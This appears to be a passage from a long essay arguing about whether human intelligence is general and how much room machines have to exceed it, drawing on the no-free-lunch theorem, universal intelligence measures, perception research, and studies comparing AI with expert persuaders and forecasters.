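In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) proposed that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He compared the mind to a collection of idiot savants, each brilliant in its own domain, such as spatial relations or other people's emotional expressions, and useless elsewhere. Combining them lets the mind do more but never removes all its blind spots. They can also interfere with one another. Tooby recalled being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his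 fear of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

Tooby concluded that nobody will find a master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding computing power won't produce one. But he didn't think this limited AI to the human level. He argued that evolution has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible programs, so engineers could build a limitless variety of new savants, some of which would detect relationships that no one has noticed.

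Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences, and that researchers should therefore stop treating human-level AI and AGI as the same thing.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards gave a more mathematical version of the argument in a 2022 podcast interview. He said that, according to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm can outperform all others on every task, so a system that is good at literally anything is impossible. He added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody cares about, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people do care about. He still doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

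LeCun told Manyika that the same theorem rules out a completely general intelligence, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the main results for machine learning in the 1990s. Suppose a forager knows eight kinds of berry, which are red or black, large or small, and smooth or hairy. Each kind is either safe or poisonous. The forager has learned whether each of six kinds is safe and has to predict the other two. There are four possibilities: both are safe, both are poisonous, only the first is safe, or only the second is safe.

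If the forager predicts that both are safe, the prediction is completely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and completely wrong in one. If all four are equally likely, the forager's average score is

(100% + 50% + 50% + 0%) / 4 = 50%.

Any other prediction gets the same four scores in a different order, so it also averages 50%, whatever the forager learned from the first six kinds. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a similar case using bowls of oatmeal. It shows that if every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, every learner averages 50% on the ones it hasn't seen, however many examples there are.

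The theorem also applies to learners that choose between methods. Cross-validation, a standard technique in machine learning, tests several methods on data they were not trained on and keeps whichever does best. Averaged over all possible labellings, it does no better than keeping whichever does worst.

This limit on intelligence is less severe than it sounds, because it depends entirely on the assumption that every labelling is equally likely. Under that assumption, each kind of berry is as likely to be poisonous as not, and learning about one kind tells you nothing about any other. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, points out that learning is then impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say that the assumption amounts to explicitly assuming that nobody can learn.

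### Learning in a world with patterns

There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to label eight kinds of berry as safe or poisonous. Safety depends on at most one feature in only eight of them. In two of these, the berries are all safe or all poisonous. In the other six, one of the three features separates the safe berries from the poisonous ones, and either value of that feature can mark the safe ones. Suppose a forager looks for a rule of this sort, uses it if it fits all six known kinds, and guesses if no such rule fits.

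Any two of the eight simple rules disagree about at least four kinds of berry. Only two kinds are unknown, so at most one rule fits the six known kinds. If the world follows a simple rule, the forager finds it and scores 100%.

This success is offset by worse predictions in other worlds. In 24 of them, a simple rule fits the first six kinds of berry but fails for at least one of the remaining two, and the forager does worse than chance, with an average score of 33%. In the remaining 224, the average is 50%. Over all 256 worlds, the average is exactly 50%, as the theorem requires. But if the poisonous berries really are the red ones, worse predictions in the other worlds don't harm the forager, because those worlds don't exist.

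Tooby's iron law is true in this example, because the assumption that helps the forager in some worlds hurts in others. But the law is supposed to describe programs operating in our world, and it doesn't follow that an assumption that helps with one real task must hurt with another. Learning to count, for example, helps with trade and cooking and does not obviously make anyone worse at anything.

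AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, makes a similar point about machines. An AI has to do well only in our universe, not in every possible one, and the laws of our universe create patterns that make good predictions possible. The theorem has not prevented people from using these patterns in science for centuries.

LeCun also argues from complexity. He told Manyika that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. This is correct. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of ones and zeros of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. But physicists have summarised an enormous range of observations in a few equations, so our world is one of the rare compressible ones, and its rarity doesn't make it any harder to learn about.

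The theorem does show that every learner needs some assumption about the world because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, no universal learning algorithm can work from data alone. They add that many standard algorithms take a set of hypotheses from the user along with the data, rather than having one fixed assumption built in. The algorithm then does as well as it can with those hypotheses. People also change their assumptions, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

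So the theorem can't show that the assumptions built into human minds fit only foraging, because it would be just as true of a being that could master every science in our universe. It also doesn't limit how well any particular task can be done, since for every possible labelling of the berries, some learner labels every berry correctly.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do them better. This argument would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example in which tasks share most of what has to be learned. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes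 she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town. If the town has 20 places to visit, one map covers the routes between all 190 pairs of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but they warn that tasks can also interfere with one another. Which effect matters more depends on the tasks. Driving to the shops and driving to the office have a lot in common, while folding proteins and folding laundry have very little.

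### Giving simple worlds more weight

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't treat all environments equally. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

which adds up its results over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

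With such a weighting, learners no longer all have the same average score. Suppose in the berry example we give half the weight to the eight simple worlds and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 248. The forager who looks for simple rules then averages 74%, while someone who guesses at random still averages 50%.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could perform strongly across every computable environment. This is a good argument against the possibility of a perfect score, but a system can score highly without doing well in most environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. The measure therefore rewards specialising in environments with short descriptions.

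The length of a description also depends on the programming language. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), anyone free to choose the language can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in a single environment of their choice. The most intelligent agent by this measure, Hutter's AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure can't be used directly to test real systems. Legg and Hutter replaced the assumption that all worlds are equally likely with the more reasonable one that simple worlds matter more, but they didn't find a neutral way to compare minds.

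### What a brain could learn with unlimited time

Hassabis bases his distinction between general and universal intelligence on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step computation. He argues that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

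Human intelligence is plainly general in one sense: a patient person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including a chess engine. But if the engine examines ten million positions before choosing a move, and a person needs one minute for each, the person would take 19 years to choose the move, working day and night. They would also be following instructions, which doesn't require understanding chess.

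Goldfeder and colleagues reply that limits on time, memory and attention are what matter in practice, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt. Within those limits, they argue, people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. The reply is convincing as far as Hassabis's theoretical claim goes. A cheap laptop with unlimited extra storage would also be universal in Turing's sense, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. (The physicist David Deutsch has based a more ambitious argument about human understanding on universality.)

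The infinitesimal fraction of possible tasks that humans can learn is also a poor measure of human limits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images ten dots wide and ten high. If they were sorted into two groups, listing the group for each image would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the computer storage ever built. Nearly all of the possible sortings have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Nobody has a reason to learn one of these, and no human or machine could.

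Goldfeder and colleagues also write that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Yet people have found many of them. LeCun lists chess, calculating tables of logarithms and solving integrals, which people once thought showed great intelligence and now leave to computers. There may be other, unnoticed blind spots, but the feeling of being general isn't strong evidence either way.

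### Playing chess and inventing it

Hassabis's more interesting reply was that he finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Carlsen's memory and time are limited, so he may not play perfectly, but people invented both the game and the computers that now beat them at it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already made a similar point in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). He took Richards's list of things that no single AI would ever do, such as folding proteins and managing traffic, and changed each task to building a system that does it. He then imagined giving a young John von Neumann, the mathematician, the relevant scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years for each problem. Byrnes wasn't sure that von Neumann would succeed, but he thought the idea was hardly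 outlandish.

Byrnes argues that building a system to fold proteins takes many of the same skills as building one to direct traffic, even though the skills needed to do the tasks themselves have almost nothing in common. In both cases, someone has to understand a problem, find out what others know about it, and design and test a solution. An AI as general as a competent human that didn't know how to fold proteins could download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the research and try to invent it.

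This is a good answer to the proteins and laundry example. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that the best protein folder will be a specialist, but a general system could build or use that specialist. They also mention how easy it now is to write a program that beats Carlsen, which is a reason to think people can reach that level of chess if they can use tools.

Richards had anticipated part of this reply. He observed that society already works this way, with some people specialising in art and others in science, and asked whether we would call that an AGI. Byrnes would, and adds that an AI could copy itself and train other AIs for work it couldn't do. But if we credit an AI with everything its helpers can do, we should compare it with a whole civilisation, and count what chess engines can do as part of human intelligence.

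The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to Byrnes's argument, since designing a learner in response to evidence is itself a way of learning. In a world without patterns, von Neumann's protein folder would do no better than chance. The argument works because research methods that succeed on one problem in our world often help with others, which we know from experience.

It also leaves H, the best that any unaided human can do, unchanged. Building a crane doesn't make a person stronger, and someone who writes a chess engine may still be a weak chess player. LeCun is right that people have severe limits on what they can do in their heads. But those limits matter much less to what people can bring about, because people can often find a way around them.

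### Science without selection for science

Another argument for generality starts from Wallace's puzzle. People do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although natural selection never favoured either. Abilities that spread for other reasons must therefore work on a huge variety of new problems. Some people define general intelligence as whatever makes this possible.

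The If Anyone Builds It page argues by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the sea, but neither could survive the other's dive. Humans have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and go deeper than the whale, although our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. The page concludes that selection somehow made our ancestors good at solving problems in a broad sense.

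On this view, generality comes in degrees. Humans are not universal, since unaided people can't play chess as well as the best machines, but they are far more general than Deep Blue, which could play only chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo was more general than Deep Blue, because later versions of its method mastered chess and Atari video games as well as Go. (DeepMind trained those systems separately for each kind of game, so the method was more general than any one trained system.) According to the page, nobody has a formal theory of generality, or a way to count problems in order to measure it.

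The argument from zero selection is strong evidence that abilities can work far outside the conditions that produced them. It disproves any claim that people can do only what selection favoured. But it doesn't show how far human abilities extend, because it starts from a list of successes. Any sciences that people could never develop would be missing from that list.

It also doesn't show that selection favoured problem-solving in general, because people could equally have achieved these successes by combining and extending narrower abilities through teaching, writing and instruments.

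### A dilemma about evolved tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people have an incredible ability to adapt "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Because of the grain problem, that range could be almost any size, and the argument faces difficulties whichever size we choose.

If we describe evolved tasks narrowly, as things like spearing antelope, digging up tubers and recognising relatives, then particle physics, reading and playing the violin are not evolved tasks. But people learn all of these to a very high level, so on this description they are not limited to the tasks they evolved to solve.

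If we instead describe evolved tasks broadly, as things like working out what causes what and anticipating what others will do, they include physics, and people's success at physics is no longer a problem for the argument. But they also include chess, because a chess player has to anticipate what an opponent will do. Chess was the main example of a task people didn't evolve to solve, and it now counts as an evolved task that people do badly, although the argument says they excel at evolved tasks. Few other tasks are left out, apart from things like multiplying enormous numbers in a second or memorising long strings of random digits. Hassabis could accept that human intelligence is specialised in this sense, because the specialism would cover nearly everything people want to do.

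A description in between, such as understanding how physical things behave, might include physics and leave out chess. This fits the idea that evolution prepared us for survival in the physical world, but it also leaves out category theory and theorems about infinite sets, which people have discovered and proved. We could adjust the description again to include pure mathematics, and keep adjusting it until the range contained everything people do well and nothing they do badly. The claim that people do well within their evolved range would then be true by definition.

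To avoid this, researchers would have to decide how broadly to describe evolved tasks before looking at how well people do them, and then predict which new tasks people will find impossible to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues don't attempt this, and it would be very hard to do well.

The dilemma doesn't refute the weaker version of step 2, that people can't reach a high level at many tasks outside the range. But this version doesn't depend on claims about evolution, because any finite mind will be unable to do many things.

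### Doing modern tasks badly

The best way to save the argument is to claim that people do modern tasks badly compared with what is possible, rather than that they can't learn them. People can play chess, for example, but LeCun complains that they are terrible at it. Physics then doesn't refute the argument, because human physicists might also be terrible compared with some other mind.

Chess is a good test because players have ratings that predict their results. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win

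1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. People and engines mostly play within their own groups, so their ratings aren't on exactly the same scale, and subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the gap. But there is no doubt about its direction or that it is large. Carlsen has reached a higher rating than any other human, and he would expect to lose heavily in a match against the best engines.

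So H is well below T, the best that any agent could do, on at least one modern task. But people can also learn a great deal, as the same scale shows. Carlsen was once a beginner, and he would now beat a beginner about as reliably as an engine would beat him. He improved through study and practice at a game no forager ever played. For the first few decades of computer chess, the best people could beat every machine. Whether human chess is good depends on whether we compare it with the best engine or with a person who has just learned the rules. We can't use the ratings to settle this by measuring how close anyone is to perfect play, because nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have.

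Chess is also a convenient example for arguing that people are bad at modern tasks, because its rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can try out millions of moves in simulation. An experimental physicist may need years and a new machine to find out whether an idea is right. A computer's ability to search through possibilities helps much less there, so we can't assume that human physics is as far below the best possible physics as Carlsen is below the best chess engine.

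A more serious problem is that this defence works only if people do modern tasks badly because the tasks are modern. LeCun attributes people's weakness at chess to a lack of the speed and memory needed to explore enough moves. But people have the same slow nerve cells and limited memory when they hunt, and those limits would hold back performance on any task that requires a lot of fast searching, old or new. People also fall short at things our ancestors certainly did. Many animals run faster than we do, and dogs are much better at following a scent. To show that a task's novelty matters, someone would have to compare old and new tasks that make similar demands on speed and memory, and find that people come closer to the best possible performance on the old ones.

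Novelty plausibly still makes some difference, since selection had no opportunity to improve performance at physics or chess directly. If so, there is probably a lot of room to outperform people in science, mathematics and engineering, and we should expect AI to surpass them by the widest margins in these fields. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly suggest building specialised AI for problems such as statistical inference with very many variables, where accuracy now matters and human judgement is weak.

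## The argument that AI has little room to beat humans at evolved tasks

Another argument about limits is that selection has had time to make most of the possible improvements at evolved tasks. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, for example, and each inherited improvement that gave its carriers more offspring could spread. On evolved tasks, H, the best that any unaided human can do, should therefore be close to T, the best that any agent could do. If so, machines can far outperform people at modern tasks such as chess, but only slightly at evolved tasks such as recognising objects or winning over other people.

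This argument is easier to test than the claim that human intelligence is specialised, because for some tasks researchers can calculate T and compare human performance with it.

### Measuring headroom

Vision researchers calculate T using an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the information it receives. Suppose the task is to say whether a noisy image contains a faint spot. Some images without a spot will look by chance as if they have one, so even the ideal observer makes mistakes. Researchers measure sensitivity by d′ ("d-prime"), which is the difference between the average strength of the evidence when there is a spot and when there isn't, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

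In 1958 Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall proposed comparing people with the ideal observer by a measure they called efficiency. In tasks like this one it equals the square of the ratio of the two sensitivities. If a person has a d′ of 1.4 and the ideal observer has a d′ of 2.0, the person's efficiency is

(1.4 / 2.0)² = 0.49.

The ratio is squared because averaging n independent samples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so d′ grows with the square root of the amount of evidence. The ideal observer would only match the person if it lost 51% of its samples, so the person in effect uses about half of the information in the image.

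Whether this leaves much room for improvement depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the observer sees two images and has to pick the one with the spot. With a d′ of 1.4, the observer is right 84% of the time, and with a d′ of 2.0, 92%. A perfect machine would therefore be right only eight more times in a hundred, but it would make half as many mistakes.

### Where people come close to the best possible

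The most famous evidence that evolved abilities can be nearly perfect comes from night vision. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed very dim flashes of blue-green light to people who had been sitting in the dark. To see a flash reliably, people needed between 54 and 148 photons to reach the eye. Most of these never reached a light-sensitive cell, and the researchers estimated that the cells absorbed only 5 to 14. The flash covered about 500 rods, the cells we use in dim light, so few rods were likely to have absorbed two photons. A single rod must therefore respond to a single photon, which is the smallest possible amount of light.

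Jonathan Tinsley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues reported in 2016 that people can sometimes notice a single photon. In each trial, a volunteer said which of two moments had contained the photon. Three volunteers completed more than 30,000 trials, of which about 2,400 counted as single-photon trials. They were right on 51.6% of those, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, but on 60% when they felt most confident.

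People can also be very good at combining their senses. In a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, people judged the height of a ridge by looking at it, by feeling it between finger and thumb, or by doing both. If each sense gives an unbiased estimate with independent errors, the best method is to average the two and give more weight to the more reliable one. When the standard deviations of the errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the best combined estimate is

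σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With errors of 3 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch, the formula gives a combined variance of 9 × 16 / 25 = 5.76. The combined error is the square root, 2.4 millimetres, which is smaller than the error of either sense alone. Sight gets 64% of the weight and touch 36%. When Ernst and Banks made the visual image noisier in some trials, people relied more on touch by roughly the amount the formula predicts. People's errors when using both senses were also close to the predicted ones.

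Selection may not fully explain this impressive ability. Monica Gori and colleagues found in 2008 that children younger than about eight don't combine sight and touch in this way. People might learn to do it from years of handling things they can see. If so, humans may have evolved a general ability to learn how far to trust each source of information.

### Where people fall short

In a 2018 review of perception research, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison described eight classes of suboptimal decisions. For example, if a target appears in 90% of images, the best policy is to report a target unless there is good evidence against it. People shift towards reporting it, but usually not far enough. They also misjudge how confident they should be, trade speed against accuracy badly, and in some experiments weight their senses incorrectly.

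Efficiency can be very low even when the task looks ancient. In 1995 Bosco Tjan and colleagues found that people were only 3–8% efficient at identifying simple solid shapes, such as cones and pyramids, in images covered with random visual noise. Animals have needed to recognise solid objects for as long as they have had good eyes, so the evolutionary argument should predict a much higher figure. Our ancestors may never have looked at objects through that kind of noise, but if the evolved task excludes such images, it is so narrow that we can no longer conclude much from the argument about recognising objects in general.

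Rahnev and Denison think researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build detailed models of what people do. One of their reasons is that "optimal" is too flexible a term. An error can look like the best policy once we assume that the observer is trying to save effort or expects a different kind of image. This is a problem for the evolutionary argument, because the claim that selection has made us nearly optimal then fits any result.

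### Better senses, memory and speed

Even where people use their senses perfectly, a machine with better senses can outperform them. In the 1942 experiment, rods absorbed only about one in ten of the photons that reached the eye. Some superconducting detectors register more than 90% of the photons that reach them. In Tinsley's task, a machine that detected 90% and guessed on the rest would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 51.6% for people. Rods can already respond to a single photon, and nothing can respond to less, but a machine could still do much better than people at this task.

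The same is true of the ridge. The best possible combination of two senses with errors of 3 and 4 millimetres has an error of 2.4 millimetres. Adding a third sense with an error of 1 millimetre could reduce a machine's error to about 0.9. The human result is the best possible only for an agent that has to rely on human eyes and fingers. So the headroom depends on how we describe the task, with almost none if the task is to judge the height from these two signals and a lot if it is just to judge the height.

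Memory and speed can also give machines an advantage, even in recognising faces. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported that the best of four algorithms matched pairs of face photographs about as accurately as professional forensic examiners. Averaging one examiner's judgement with the algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners', so the examiners must have missed some of the information in the photographs. Comparing photographs of strangers isn't quite what selection favoured, but a machine can also store millions of faces and search them in seconds, which nobody could do even with people they have met.

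### Why selection stops short

In a 2009 paper on drugs and other ways of enhancing human abilities, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested asking of any proposed improvement why we haven't already evolved it. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge and gave three kinds of good answer. The trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time, selection may favour something other than what we want, or selection may have been unable to produce the improvement. They were writing about human bodies, but their answers are also a useful checklist for machines.

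Many of the limits on brains are physical. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which is roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A forager whose brain used another 20 watts would have needed about 400 extra kilocalories every day. A large data centre can use several million times as much power as a brain. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about the limits of brains and machines, lists other constraints. A bigger head has to fit through a birth canal that can't be much wider in an animal that walks upright. A bigger brain also produces more heat, and the areas that seem to matter most for general intelligence are far apart, so they need long connections that use a lot of resources. Packing smaller neurons more tightly would shorten the connections, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random.

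The second answer is that selection favours reproduction, which sometimes conflicts with accuracy. Suppose running away from a rustle in the grass uses one unit of energy, and ignoring a predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%, so most of a well-adapted animal's escapes will be false alarms, and it will score badly on how often it is right about predators. The blog post makes a similar point about social life. Likeable people can benefit from others' intelligence without doing the thinking themselves, so selection may have favoured charm at the expense of reasoning.

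Evolution could not make some improvements. Signals travel at about 120 metres per second in the fastest human nerve fibres and more than a million times faster in optical fibre, but selection could not turn nerves into glass. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change would make worse even though a very different design would be better. In human eyes, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have their nerve fibres behind the light-sensitive cells and no blind spot. Evolving that arrangement in humans would probably require many generations of people with worse eyes.

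Selection also weakens as performance improves, because each further improvement makes less difference to how many children people have. In a population of 10,000, chance matters more than selection once a genetic variant's advantage falls below about 1 in 20,000. A variant that saved one child in every 50,000 would be about as likely to disappear as one that did nothing.

None of this shows how far H is below T on any particular task, but the checklist fits the evidence from perception. It is hard to think of a reason why selection or learning could not have found the right weights to give sight and touch, and the weights people use are close to those. Machines differ from brains in their materials, their energy supply and the purposes people build them for, so for most tasks at least one of Bostrom and Sandberg's answers is available. A general belief that evolution optimizes well therefore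 gives us little reason to expect machines to stop improving near the human level.

### Trade-offs

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) disputes the assumption that the limit of intelligence is far above us. He observes that physical quantities such as speed and temperature have limits, infers that intelligence must have one too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But we can't infer where a limit is from the fact that it exists. The limit on speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is about 24 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

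Kelly's better argument is about trade-offs. He considers it a rule of engineering that nothing can be the best at everything. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, but they have other abilities that are much weaker than ours. Machines as a class have surpassed human bodies at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Kelly expects minds to follow the same pattern.

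This doesn't imply that people are near the ceiling on any particular task. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed us in many dimensions and denies only that one system will exceed us in all of them. If a different specialised machine beat people at each evolved task, Kelly would be right, and the claim that AI has little room to beat humans at those tasks would be false.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related argument, which the blog post on organic lunches describes and answers. Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked so that raising one lowers another. Becoming more attentive, for example, might make your memory worse. As evidence, he cites savants, who are brilliant at some things and severely impaired at others. In the post's interpretation, both Kelly and Hoel think that humans already balance these abilities well, or that if we don't, we can build narrow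 AI systems to beat a general one.

The post replies that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, whereas linked sliders would make one ability fall as another rose. Savants are rare, and some have no obvious impairments, so their talents don't seem to require a sacrifice. The effects of health and schooling could be hiding a trade-off, but the post's stronger argument is that many known trade-offs come from having a brain of limited size and energy inside an animal that also has to digest food, fight off infections and get on with its neighbours. A machine could do without all three. Even if every mind faces trade-offs, the human compromise suits an animal that has to survive and reproduce, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best one for recognising faces or winning arguments.

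Speed is an even clearer exception to the slider argument. Bostrom calls a mind that thinks much as we do, but several orders of magnitude faster, a "speed superintelligence". It would be better than us at almost anything with a deadline, without giving up one kind of thinking for another. The speed would require hardware and electricity, but these are budget constraints rather than limits on how well a task can be done.

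### Tasks that leave little room for anyone

Kelly also argues that thinking can't replace experiments. He writes that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles. This exaggerates, because existing data often contain patterns that nobody has noticed, but he is right that missing information limits every agent. The missing information lowers T itself, regardless of how selection shaped our ancestors.

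The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the best-known version of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human abilities. In chess the limit is computation, so faster machines win easily. In medical research it is knowledge, which people have to gather from the world. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't limited by computation the way chess is.

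In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think these tasks have a high irreducible error, which no agent could avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people are already close to this limit.

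A common way of scoring forecasts makes the idea precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a chance p of happening and someone forecasts f, their average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

For events with a 70% chance, the first part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. Someone who forecasts 80% is ten percentage points off on every question but adds only 0.01, so a perfect forecaster would hardly beat them.

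The argument is weak because p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these events really have a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart can do no better than forecast 70% for every event and score 0.21, while someone who can will score about 0.15. Error that is irreducible for one forecaster may therefore be avoidable for another who reads more or reasons better. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

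So we need evidence from each task to know how close people are to its limit. Since Narayanan and Kapoor published their predictions, researchers have compared AI with very skilled people on persuasion and forecasting.

### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is plausibly a very old human task. A forager who could talk others into sharing food or joining a raid would have gained from it, and people everywhere argue. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce and judge arguments. If selection brings performance close to the best possible, it should have done so for persuasion.

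Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people in the UK. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The top persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

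| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. H is about the best person, not the average one, so individual results matter too. Across the first two experiments, the best individual persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems.

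The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it produced information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, so part of AI's room to beat humans at persuasion may come from making more claims, whether or not they are true.

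These results show that people are well below T at persuading strangers by text. They don't show that the AI understood its audience better than the debaters did. Its advantages were speed and memory, which brains lack. Text also handicapped the debaters. They produced about 34 words per minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation, and couldn't use their voices, faces or reputations. Our ancestors mostly persuaded people they knew, in person, and nobody has yet tested whether AI is better at that. But if we define the evolved task more broadly, as changing people's minds in conversation, AI has beaten people at it by a clear margin.

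The first three experiments also didn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people can change their opinion about a policy without acting against their own interests. The fourth came closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. But giving a few pence to a good cause goes against your interests only slightly.

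Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. So one conversation may be able to change someone's mind permanently only a little, perhaps partly because selection acted on listeners as well as speakers, and people who believed everything they heard would have done badly. Repeated conversations might have larger effects, but these experiments didn't test that.

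### AI against the best forecasters

The forecasting results are closer. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a four-month tournament, the Metaculus Cup, three times a year, with new questions every week. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

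In the previous Cup, humans had come first and second and an AI third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the tournament had about fifty questions and involved a lot of luck, so the order of the top few places means little. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which helps a program that can update every forecast day and night. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and human forecasters increasingly use AI for research, so these weren't purely human scores. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

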